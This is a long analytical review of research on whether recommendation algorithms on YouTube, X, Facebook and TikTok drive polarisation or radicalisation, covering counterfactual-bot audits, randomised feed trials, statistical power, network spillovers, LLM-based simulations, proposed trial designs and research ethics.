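Liu and colleagues defend their session length by noting that the median exposure in comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* was 101 seconds, and that political videos lasting under a minute can shift opinions on immigration and welfare. But persuasion experiments usually compare people who saw a message with people who didn't. Here, both groups watched political videos for about the same length of time, and the difference between them was half a video or less.

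The experiments on the YouTube-like site rule out large, immediate effects on the average person's views of gun control and the minimum wage. They count against the idea that a few slanted recommendations can transform most people's politics. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarise people. Their argument is reasonable for claims about quick effects on the general public, but the experiments provide little evidence about years of personalised viewing.

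Whether small effects build up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose each session moves someone's opinion by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 index, too little for these experiments to detect. If nothing fades, 30 sessions would move it by 0.3. If half of the accumulated change disappears before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.02.

The researchers resurveyed participants in two of their experiments a week later, which could have shown how quickly opinions return to normal. According to the 2023 draft, they didn't analyse those answers because they had found no substantial effects. The YouGov experiment, which produced the only two significant effects of slanted recommendations on policy opinions, had no follow-up survey.

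## Do recommendation algorithms lead people to extremist material?

Since 2019, YouTube's recommendations seem to have rarely led people to extremist channels they weren't already interested in. X's algorithm has promoted angry and hostile posts, including political posts that users say they don't want, which is a different problem from showing people mostly material they agree with.

Researchers in this field define "extremist" loosely. Some use lists of channels and others use a channel's position on a left–right scale, but neither method identifies which videos endorse violence.

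### Bots that copy a real viewer

A viewing history shows what someone watched, but not what they would have watched without recommendations. A bot that clicks on whatever YouTube suggests has the opposite limitation, because there is no real viewer to compare it with. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches:

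1. They took a sequence of 120 videos that a real American had watched on a desktop computer between October 2021 and December 2022.
2. Four bots, each logged in to YouTube, watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four.
3. One bot went on to watch the viewer's other 60 videos.
4. The other three followed recommendations only. One clicked the top video in the sidebar each time, one chose at random from the sidebar, and one chose at random from the homepage.
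5. The researchers compared how partisan the last 60 videos were, using a score for each channel.

Suppose that 12 of a viewer's last 60 videos are far right, while a bot that follows recommendations watches 5. The viewer watched more far-right videos than they would have by just following recommendations. Someone who studied only the bot would miss this and might blame the algorithm for those 5.

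The researchers used 125 viewing histories, 93 heavy in far-right news and 32 centrist. They deliberately chose many far-right viewers, whose histories made up only 1.12% of the 24,871 available. An ordinary survey would have included too few of them to study.

### What the bots watched

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the viewer. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material in a viewer's history. According to the researchers' regression, replacing 20 centrist videos with far-right ones among the first 60 watched would widen the gap for the bot that clicked the top sidebar video by roughly 0.08, or one standard deviation of the partisanship scores.

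Contrary to the rabbit-hole theory, the bots didn't drift towards more extreme videos over time. People who watch a few far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them later, but bots with the same recent history watched milder videos once they followed recommendations. The later viewing therefore seems to reflect a change in the person's interests rather than an overreaction by the algorithm.

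In a second experiment, bots copied far-right viewers and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos.

However, if a bot kept watching far-right videos, its sidebar stayed almost as partisan as before. YouTube was still personalising recommendations to fit a partisan taste. These recommendations were milder than what the heaviest viewers chose, but a viewer could be in a filter bubble even if the algorithm never made it narrower than their own choices would.

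The experiment also can't show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommendations. The real viewers saw recommendations in 2021 and 2022, and may have clicked on them to reach some of the videos that the researchers attribute to the viewers' preferences. To measure the effect of switching recommendations off, researchers would need viewers who couldn't see any.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They ran the bots in early 2023, some time after people had watched the original videos, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Their data excluded viewing on phones, and they gave every video on a channel the same partisanship score.

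The results also apply only to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm changes, which the company said cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Researchers can't recreate the earlier system, so the early warnings about rabbit holes could have been right at the time.

### Who watches extremist channels?

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined surveys with records of what 1,181 Americans did online in 2020. A small group of people who had already expressed high racial and gender resentment accounted for most of the exposure to "alternative and extremist" channels. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for the channels' videos, and rarely followed them when they did.

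This counts against the idea that YouTube was turning large numbers of uninterested viewers into an extremist audience in 2020. The researchers suggest that the 2019 changes may be one reason. But the resentment people felt before their viewing in 2020 could itself have come from videos they watched in earlier years.

The algorithm also affects what subscribers see, because subscribing to a channel prompts YouTube to recommend its videos. Recommendations may therefore keep people watching channels they found by other means. Even rare introductions to extremist channels can matter, because YouTube has over 250 million American users. If recommendations introduced one in 10,000 of them to an extremist channel each year, that would be 25,000 people.

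A randomised trial shows that recommendations can change what people watch. For *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent users. For two weeks, a browser extension played videos from balanced news channels in the background for some of them, which altered the history that YouTube used to make predictions. YouTube then recommended more news to these users, and they watched more of it. A banner telling people about the benefits of news had no effect.

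Yu and colleagues found that recommendations affected later viewing more than viewing affected later recommendations. This seems to conflict with the view that YouTube simply reflects its users' tastes. The two findings are compatible if recommendations strongly influence viewing but have not pushed most people towards extremes since 2019. Watching more news had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or support for democratic norms. The trial tested mainstream news, so people might respond differently to recommendations for extremist videos.

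### Audits that blame the algorithm

*Systematic review*, a 2022 literature review of YouTube's recommendations, covered seven studies of pathways to extremist content. Six of them implicated the recommender system. One found that a viewer could get from an anti-extremism video to an extremist one in two clicks, though this doesn't show how many viewers do.

In another of the seven studies, researchers tracked participants' viewing and found that 9.2% had watched a video from an extremist channel and 22.1% had watched one from a looser network that ranges from white nationalists to conservatives and libertarians. These percentages don't show how people reached the videos.

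*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) used "sock puppets", which are bots with an invented political identity. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average recommendation to the most left-wing bots moved from −0.75 to −0.79 as they followed successive recommendations. For the most right-wing bots, it moved from +0.77 to +0.79. These shifts towards the extremes were very small, but both groups received heavily one-sided recommendations throughout. That looks more like a filter bubble than a rabbit hole, although without human viewers for comparison, the audit can't show whether people would have chosen anything different.

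*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that audit findings about TikTok reproduce poorly and stay valid only for a short time. Studies cited in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) report that the platform's recommendations favoured Republican content during the 2024 US presidential race and rewarded divisive messages during Germany's 2025 election. Favouring one party's content is not the same as promoting extremism. Another study cited there argues that TikTok's algorithm promotes self-radicalisation, but that claim concerns people's beliefs, which an audit of recommendations can't measure.

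A press investigation by Siddiqui and Merrill, cited in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), reported that X was pushing hate speech and extremist content into "For You" pages. If so, X may behave differently from YouTube. But to attribute what a particular user sees to the algorithm, researchers would still need to know how much of it the user would have found through the accounts they follow.

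### Angry posts on Twitter and X

People engage with posts that annoy them as well as posts they enjoy, so engagement-based ranking needn't produce an agreeable feed.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

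| Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets | Difference (s.d.) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

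Twitter's algorithm promoted angry tweets, especially political ones, and people wanted the political tweets it chose less than those they would have seen in chronological order. This fits poorly with a filter bubble in which software gives people what they like, but it doesn't rule out a filter bubble, because a tweet that insults the other party can be hostile and still match the reader's politics.

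Milli and colleagues also worked out which ten tweets each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked them by that person's stated preferences. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore make feeds both calmer and more like filter bubbles. However, the ten tweets came from a pool of only about 20 per person, half of which the engagement-based algorithm had selected. People might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them.

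The researchers didn't ask about political violence, and the ratings capture a reaction to each tweet, not lasting affective polarisation. The effects may fade within minutes. In the Facebook and Instagram trials, which measured attitudes over months, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, measures how closely the values in posts promoted by X's algorithm match users' own. The researchers asked 715 American X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and pleasure, and used a language model to judge which values appeared in posts from the accounts they followed. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied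 by the posts the algorithm promoted, and scored the match from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The algorithm's promotion of those posts had a slightly negative correlation with people's values, at −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was just above zero for Republicans.

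The researchers measured values, not anger. The values X promoted most included rule-following, security and tradition, and someone who cares little about tradition won't necessarily be furious at a post that celebrates it. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) nevertheless presents these results as evidence about outrage, and Gault (2026) uses the word "ragebait" in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*.

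Epstein and colleagues suspect that X's algorithm promotes outrage by counting angry replies as interest. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Among Democrats, replies did go slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. But replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, and the team analysed 961 engagements from 149 people. If the same share applies to those, the argument is based on about 65 replies. The researchers say that future work must test the mechanism causally.

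The study also covered only posts from accounts that people already followed, so it can't show whether X introduces users to extremists they don't follow, which is the central worry about recommendations. The trial by Gauthier and colleagues included posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and found more posts from political activists and less news in the algorithmic feed.

X may have changed since the researchers collected their data in September and October 2024. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, claimed the platform has cut recommendations of rage-provoking posts by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't check this claim from the newer code X has published.

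### Does seeing radical material radicalise people?

Even if an algorithm led people to extremist material, they might not be persuaded by it. A 2022 review by Wolfowicz and colleagues of 4 experiments and 49 observational studies covers exposure by any route, through television, video games and other media as well as the internet, so it can't isolate the effect of recommendations.

In the experiments, people briefly saw material that researchers expected to increase cognitive radicalisation. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.08, where g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. On a 100-point scale of support for political violence with a standard deviation of 20, that would be a rise of 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate for people with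 aggressive personalities was 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.25). This interval overlaps heavily with the overall one, so the higher estimate is weak evidence that aggressive people are more susceptible.

The observational studies give larger numbers, expressed as correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things go together. Passive exposure means seeing radical content, while active exposure means interacting with it or with other people about it.

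| Exposure to radical content online | Cognitive radicalisation | Behavioural radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | r = 0.24 | r = 0.23 |
| Active | r = 0.22 | r = 0.28 |

Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other statistically accounts for, here between 5 and 8%. Wolfowicz and colleagues consider the correlations with behavioural radicalisation large compared with those for other known risk factors.

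The experimental and observational figures use different scales. With two groups of equal size, a g of 0.08 converts to an r of about 0.04, a sixth of the correlation between passive exposure and cognitive radicalisation. Part of the gap may be a real effect of greater exposure, because someone who has watched radical videos for years has seen far more than a participant in a single session. Some of it probably arises because people with radical views look for radical material.

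This reverse causation could produce the whole correlation. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 support political violence, and that 40 of them seek out radical content online. Of the other 900, 108 come across it. Even if the content changes nobody's mind, 40% of the supporters have seen it, compared with 12% of the others.

| | Support violence | Don't support violence |
|---|---|---|
| Saw radical content | 40 | 108 |
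| Didn't see it | 60 | 792 |

In this invented group, 27% of those who saw radical content support violence, compared with 7% of those who didn't. The correlation is 0.24, the same as in the review, even though the content had no effect.

Wolfowicz and colleagues judged most of the studies low quality. Following the same people over time should help show whether exposure or radicalisation came first. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months in between. They asked whether participants would support organisations that shared their views on issues such as abortion or immigration even if those organisations sometimes broke the law or resorted to violence. This comes close to measuring cognitive radicalisation, although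 breaking the law could mean only an illegal sit-in.

The researchers compared 52 people whose scores rose unusually far with 286 whose scores stayed near the average change. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language about grievances. Channels that were especially popular with the first group used 39.8% more angry language than those popular with the second.

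These differences are less certain than they appear. For their statistical tests, the researchers drew 100,000 videos per group from people's histories, but the videos in the first group came from only 52 people. The method used to identify those people was also prone to picking up random variation. Each participant answered questions about two issues, and the researchers used whichever score had risen more. Even if nobody's views had changed, random variation in the answers would make the larger of the two changes positive on average. Some of the 52 may simply have given unusually mild answers the first time.

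The researchers also did not separate videos that YouTube recommended from those people searched for. Angry language in the videos the first group watched fell by 31% between the first quarter of the year and the last, while in the other group it rose by 11%. If recommendations had been leading the first group towards increasingly extreme videos, one would expect angry language in what they watched to have increased.

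## What could these trials fail to detect?

Trials that follow individual users for a few weeks or months can rule out large, quick effects on the average participant. They could miss effects on rare outcomes, effects on people who don't take part, effects that take years to develop, and effects that work through a whole society. Most of the null results (findings of no detectable effect) concern affective polarisation, and few of the trials measured support for political violence. But these gaps don't show that there is a hidden effect, and people who accept the null results can answer each of these objections.

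### Rare outcomes

Researchers usually plan a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size at the 5% significance threshold. For a yes-or-no outcome, the smallest such effect is about:

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

n is the number of people in each group, and p is the base rate, the share who would answer yes without the treatment. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. The figures below are illustrative.

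| People per group | Base rate | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 11,700 | 2% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 11,700 | 0.1% | 0.12 percentage points |
| 50 | 20% | 22 percentage points |

The first two rows use roughly the group size in Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook trial. If 2% of people supported political violence, each group would contain 234 supporters. For the trial to detect an effect, the treatment would have to change the minds of about 60 of them, or about a quarter.

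In the second row, the detectable difference is larger than the base rate, which suggests that the trial could miss even the complete elimination of the outcome. The formula is only rough for something so rare, and if everyone answered accurately, a difference between 12 cases and none would be easy to detect. But if 1% of each group ticked yes or no at random, their answers would add about 58 false cases to each group. The researchers would then be comparing 70 cases with 58, and would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting that every real case had disappeared.

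The sample size in the last row is close to that of the Twitter trial in East Jerusalem. With groups that small, support for violence would have to more than double, or almost disappear, for researchers to detect the change reliably.

A trial of 11,700 people cannot measure behavioural radicalisation, because violent acts are much rarer than violent opinions. If 2% of people support political violence and 1% of those supporters commit it at some point in their lives, a group of that size would include two or three offenders.

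A trial this large could miss a small effect on support for violence, but it would easily detect a major cause, provided that the researchers asked about such support and that removing the cause reversed its effect. If personalisation accounted for half of that support, switching it off would lower the share from 2% to 1%, twice the smallest difference the trial could detect. Scales from 0 to 100 also give more information than yes-or-no answers. Stray and colleagues used such a scale and ruled out even a modest average fall in support for partisan violence over a few months of re-ranking.

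### People who don't take part

Everyone in these trials volunteered. People who distrust universities and technology companies, or who have something to hide from the police, are presumably less likely to volunteer. Platforms also ban some of their most extreme users, so a trial that recruits existing users can't include them.

If a few susceptible people do take part, a large effect on them may barely change the average. A subgroup test compares treated and untreated people who shared some trait before the trial began. Suppose a trial has 10,000 people per group, including 50 at high risk, and that suppressing personalisation lowers support for violence among the high-risk people from 40% to 25%. The treated group's average would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. A subgroup test would probably miss the change too, because with 50 high-risk people on each side the smallest detectable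 difference is 27 points. With 500 on each side, it would be about 9 points.

The subgroup results from Nyhan and colleagues therefore apply to ordinary partisans with one-sided feeds, of whom the trial included many. They provide little evidence about people close to supporting violence.

In a more recent report from the same Meta project, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) showed participants about 70% less feed content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), 23% of Facebook users accounted for 80% of exposure to these sources, and such content made up at least 14% of what the most exposed 2.5% saw. The researchers detected no effect on false beliefs, polarisation, trust in the media or attitudes to the election, even among people who had seen a lot of this content before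 the trial.

That counts against the idea that the average concealed a large effect on heavy users. But in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that the estimates for the heaviest consumers are less precise. The change also removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Support for violence was not among the outcomes, and someone who sees many false stories isn't necessarily at risk of supporting it.

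AdNews also reports that most of the exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow. This lets defenders of the null results also argue that, if people at risk choose their own material, a trial that leaves them out may miss a great deal about radicalisation but less about the effects of personalisation.

### Weeks of treatment after years of use

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical study of Duolingo, a language-learning app, in which long-time users stop practising for a week. They would lose very little fluency, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Scientists use the term hysteresis for cases like this, where a system's present state depends on its past, so removing a cause doesn't undo its effect. If years of personalised feeds have changed someone's views,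 three months without personalisation may not change them back.

A short trial can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that long-term smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight. Someone who stopped measuring then might conclude that quitting was bad for the smokers.

The Duolingo comparison works because we already know that practice improves language skills. If the app had taught its users nothing, their skills would also be unchanged after a week without it. So hysteresis can explain why a trial missed a real effect, but we need other evidence that the effect exists.

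Trials that add something are less vulnerable to this problem, and some have found effects within weeks. People on X who turned the algorithm on became slightly more conservative on policy in seven weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say this trial is a very good example of hysteresis, because turning the algorithm off had no such effect. But different kinds of people had started on each feed, which may also explain the difference.

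Observational studies can check the trials' results without requiring anyone to give up a feed. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Garrett (2026) used two large American panel studies, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, which combined repeated surveys with records of what people did online. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This makes it harder to attribute the trials' null results entirely to their design. But Garrett did not measure polarisation or support for violence, and people who let researchers track them may also be unusual.

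### Results that expire

A finding has temporal validity if it still holds after the world has changed. Munger has lost some faith in one-off field experiments about online behaviour because platforms change so fast that the knowledge these experiments produce "decays too rapidly". Scientists normally repeat an experiment to check whether its result still holds. Munger compares repeating the Meta trials to repeating the Vietnam War draft lottery, because the institutions and platforms have since changed.

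The trial by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues can no longer be repeated, because the researchers identified untrustworthy sources from the penalties Meta imposed after fact-checkers rated posts as false, and Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. Feeds can also change during a trial. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* is about one such change, Facebook's emergency measures after the 2020 election.

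Munger particularly objects to a claim in the 2020 deactivation paper that the study can "constrain the discussion" of social media's effects on American democracy. He thinks that readers can reasonably change their minds after reading the paper, but that nobody has worked out how far a result from one election should affect beliefs about the next.

The fairly consistent results are the best answer to this objection. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers paid people to leave Facebook, gave them chronological feeds, demoted like-minded sources, switched X's algorithm on and off, and re-ranked posts on three platforms. The effects on affective polarisation were small or undetectable every time, even though the platforms changed considerably in those years. No comparable series of trials has measured support for violence. Temporal validity is also a problem for positive findings, since the interaction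 in the East Jerusalem trial comes from Twitter in 2019 and the shift in policy opinions from X in 2023.

### When everyone else's feed stays the same

Almost all of these trials assign individuals to a feed, leaving the feeds of their friends and everyone else unchanged. A woman with a chronological feed still reads posts her friends found through the algorithm and shared. If she becomes less hostile and writes calmer posts, her friends in the comparison group may become calmer too. Both kinds of spillover make the groups more alike.

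Spillovers can be larger than the direct effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a nationwide experiment in which Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message directly produced 60,000 extra votes, and another 280,000 came from people whose friends had received it. A researcher who counted only the direct effect would have found less than a fifth of the total. Nobody has shown that hostility or support for violence spreads in the same way as turnout.

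*Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why ordinary trials miss effects that spread between users. Suppose a new feed makes each treated user write one extra post a week, and that whenever all of a user's friends write one more post each, the user writes half a post more. If everyone got the new feed, each person would write 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 extra posts a week.

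Because a trial assigns the feed at random, treated and untreated users have about the same number of treated friends. Responses to friends' posts therefore raise both groups' averages equally and cancel out when researchers subtract one from the other. If the feed directly leads each treated user to write one extra post, and every extra post prompts another half a post in response, the trial detects only the first post, which is half of the full effect. If every extra post prompted 0.9 of a post instead, the trial would detect only a tenth. Running it for longer doesn't help, because the extra responses keep arriving in both groups.

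The model covers posting, so applying it to attitudes is speculative. If it did apply, and each trial captured half of the full effect, the fall of 0.027 standard deviations (s.d.) in affective polarisation that Stray and colleagues found would become 0.054 s.d. The largest effects that Nyhan and colleagues couldn't rule out would also double, from about 0.1 s.d. to 0.2 s.d. But someone who thinks that feeds have no direct effect on their readers can accept the model and still expect no effect from changing the whole platform, because doubling zero gives zero.

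Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect trials of individuals to underestimate effects in general, although they accept that overestimates are possible. For example, if a platform demoted hostile posts for everyone, some people might learn to write hostile posts that the software doesn't recognise. A trial with a few thousand participants wouldn't give them any reason to do this, so it could overestimate the effect of demoting posts.

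### What people learn to post

Personalised feeds can also affect people who never see them, by changing what others write. Clementson argues that because ranking rewards some messages, people learn which kinds spread, and this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. Munger likewise thinks that audience feedback to content producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

A trial that changes only its participants' feeds would miss the algorithm's effect on what politicians post. Suppose, as an invented example, that politicians have learned that insults do well in an algorithmic feed, so 12% of the posts in that feed are hostile. Participants who move to a chronological feed still follow the same politicians, and 10% of the posts they see are hostile. If nobody had an algorithmic feed, politicians would gain less from insults and the figure would be 5%. The trial would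 measure a fall of 2 percentage points, but abolishing the algorithm would produce a fall of 7.

Both groups in these trials read posts from people who have already adapted to the algorithm, so the groups' attitudes could be identical even if the algorithm had made everyone more hostile. Unlike the spillovers in Trencséni's model, this effect doesn't depend on the trial finding a difference between the groups.

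The evidence that feeds change what ordinary people post is mixed. In the Bluesky trial led by William Brady, an engagement-based feed had no significant effect on what participants posted. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, participants' own posts became less toxic. Neither trial changed the incentives of politicians or influencers, whose audiences depend on ranking. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how LinkedIn's engineers group connected users to try to measure a new ranking's effects on the people who create posts as well as those who view them.

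Effects on movements are even harder to detect. If recommendations helped 30 extremists find one another and plan an attack, the average answer in a survey of thousands would barely change. Effects on norms are also hard to detect, because a person's sense of which views are acceptable depends on what everyone around them says, and a trial changes only that person's feed.

Researchers on the Meta project acknowledged this limit, writing in a passage Munger quotes that their design "cannot speak to 'general equilibrium' effects", meaning the effects once everybody has adjusted to a change. Defenders of the null results can fairly reply that a claim about society as a whole needs its own evidence. A theory could not be refuted if it dismissed every null result by citing effects no trial can measure.

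### What simulations can add

A simulation can change the feed for everyone at once. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 simulated users. They based each user's profile on a respondent to an American election survey, and a language model chose what that user posted and reposted and whom they followed. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from strangers.

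The simulated users soon sorted themselves by party. The E-I index averaged −0.84, where −1 would mean that nobody followed anyone outside their own party. The researchers interpret this as a sign that echo chambers can form without recommendation algorithms, though the platform did use a simple form of algorithmic selection to show users popular posts from strangers. It chose those posts for their popularity with other users, not by predicting what each reader would like, so these echo chambers formed without a filter bubble.

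Showing strangers' posts in chronological order made attention much more equal. The most popular user's number of followers fell from about 203 to 56. But sorting by party did not decrease. The link between extreme views and influence was weak in the original version, with a correlation of 0.11 between partisanship and number of followers, and it grew stronger under the chronological order.

These results come from a simulation that relies on a language model, which may have learned stereotypes of how Democrats and Republicans behave and would then reproduce them. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such models are hard to validate and call their findings a starting point. They also measured who followed whom, but not affective polarisation or support for violence.

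The choice of assumptions can reverse a simulation's conclusion. Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, compared a feed that favoured similar opinions with a neutral one. When people could only be drawn towards opinions near their own, the neutral feed brought them together and the like-minded feed preserved echo chambers. When distant opinions could also repel people, the neutral feed drove everyone to the extremes, and the like-minded feed slowed this by keeping opponents apart. "Radicalisation" here means ideological extremity, with opinions moving towards the ends of a scale. Araújo notes that the evidence for repulsion is mixed, so we can't tell from the model which result applies to real people.

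Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, model the feedback between users' behaviour and what an engagement-based ranking shows them. Researchers can use such models to identify what to measure, for instance whether people really move away from views they find distant, and to help choose treatments. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes using simulated users to compare several candidate treatments before testing any on people, because trials with people are slow and expensive.

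### A better trial

A trial designed to test whether personalisation radicalises people might work like this:

1. Recruit people who are at higher risk of supporting violence or who are new to the platform, so that years of earlier use don't obscure the effect.
2. Before assigning anyone, ask about their attitudes and record their networks, including the people they talk to offline.
3. Assign whole communities, such as schools, towns or online groups, to have personalisation on or off.
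4. Keep the treatment going for at least a year, and check whether it makes feeds less narrow and changes what people post.
5. Ask several times about support for specific violent acts.
6. Register one main result in advance, the average difference in support for violence between the groups as assigned. Any test of whether the effect depends on networks would use those recorded at the start, because the treatment can change later ones.

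Assigning whole communities keeps more of a person's friends in the same condition, which reduces spillovers. Companies already do this for commercial purposes. The video platform Kuaishou ran parallel experiments on 2% of its users, one assigning individuals and the other assigning clusters of connected users. According to *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), sharing between users biases estimates downwards when researchers assign individuals, and assigning clusters keeps more of that influence within the same condition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that partnerships between companies and academics to study effects on society have nevertheless assigned individuals.

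Randomising whole communities instead of individuals requires a larger sample. People in the same community tend to give similar answers, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 strangers. The number of participants has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of participants per community and r is the correlation between their answers. With 100 people per community and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3.

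If 20% of an at-risk population supported violence, researchers who randomly assigned individuals would need about 1,000 people per group to detect a fall of 5 percentage points. If they assigned whole communities instead, they would need about 3,000 people per group, from 30 communities. If 40% dropped out during the year, this second design would have to start with 5,000 per group.

A platform could run such a trial most easily, but independent researchers might manage a version on Bluesky. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains how open platforms let outsiders change feeds, apps and moderation without the company's permission. It also describes a trade-off between isolation and realism, because cutting the groups off from each other removes some of the interaction that defines a social network. Finding suitable participants could be harder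 than building the feed, because people at risk of supporting violence may not use Bluesky, and most people who join a new platform have already spent years using algorithmic feeds on others.

Even this trial would measure only cognitive radicalisation, because violent acts are too rare. If 20% of the 5,000 people in a group supported violence and 1% of those supporters ever acted on it, ten people would commit violence in their lifetimes, and probably none would do so during the trial.

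## Is it ethical to run these trials?

Researchers who suspect that ordinary feeds push people towards political violence leave their control group exposed to something they think may be dangerous. They can usually defend this when participants already use the platform, because the control group sees only what it would have seen anyway. This is harder to defend when participants are new to the platform, as in the East Jerusalem Twitter trial, or at high risk of supporting violence, as in the better trial outlined in the previous section.

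### The people whose feeds stay the same

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give some patients a new drug and others the standard treatment. They usually justify the trial by equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which option is better. If doctors already knew that the new drug was better, it would be wrong to withhold it.

The effects of personalised feeds were uncertain when Wolfowicz planned the Twitter trial, because few experiments existed. Switching personalisation off could also do harm. On Facebook, for example, the chronological feed later turned out to contain more untrustworthy content than the personalised one. On Twitter, participants who had to find accounts themselves might have looked up a jihadist preacher whom the software would not have suggested.

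Equipoise, or uncertainty about which of two feeds is more harmful, isn't enough to justify a trial when participants start with neither. The men in the trial didn't use Twitter, so they could have stayed off it. If personalisation does supply more radicalising material, the control group, whose feeds were personalised, would be harmed, probably more than most users, because those men accepted every recommendation.

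Suppose, for illustration, that joining Twitter with personalisation on made the men 5 percentage points more likely to justify suicide bombings. In a control group of 48, that would be two or three extra men. If fewer than 1% of them went on to commit violence, as among people with radical beliefs in general, the chance that the trial would produce an additional attacker would be below about 1 in 40. That risk is small, but an attacker's victims would never have agreed to it, so the participants' consent can't settle whether the trial is ethical.

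However, Twitter was legal and used by millions of people, and some of the men would probably have joined anyway. Researchers could reduce the risk by recruiting people who already plan to join, letting the control group ignore recommendations, and showing everyone at the end of the trial how to switch personalisation off. Wolfowicz's short public summary of the trial covers its design and result but not consent or safeguards, so these are criticisms of the design rather than of how the team treated the men.

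### Taking material away or adding it

Switching personalisation off is easier to defend than intensifying it. If the filter bubble theory is right, participants should benefit from less personalised feeds. A researcher who tests the theory by narrowing feeds is instead trying to cause the radicalisation they are studying.

Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content for this reason, and they warn that increasing it might worsen polarisation more than reducing it would help. For instance, suppose hostility rises only when like-minded sources supply more than 70% of a feed. Cutting their share from 54% to 36%, roughly as Nyhan and colleagues did, would have no effect on hostility, but raising it to 80% would make people more hostile. Researchers who only reduce like-minded content would wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

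The trial on X raises an ethical concern because it changed some participants' opinions. Gauthier and colleagues paid some users of the chronological feed to turn the algorithm on, and only that switch had this effect. The University of St. Gallen's ethics committee approved the trial, and the algorithmic feed was X's default, so the researchers were giving participants something most users already had. However, these participants had earlier chosen to avoid it.

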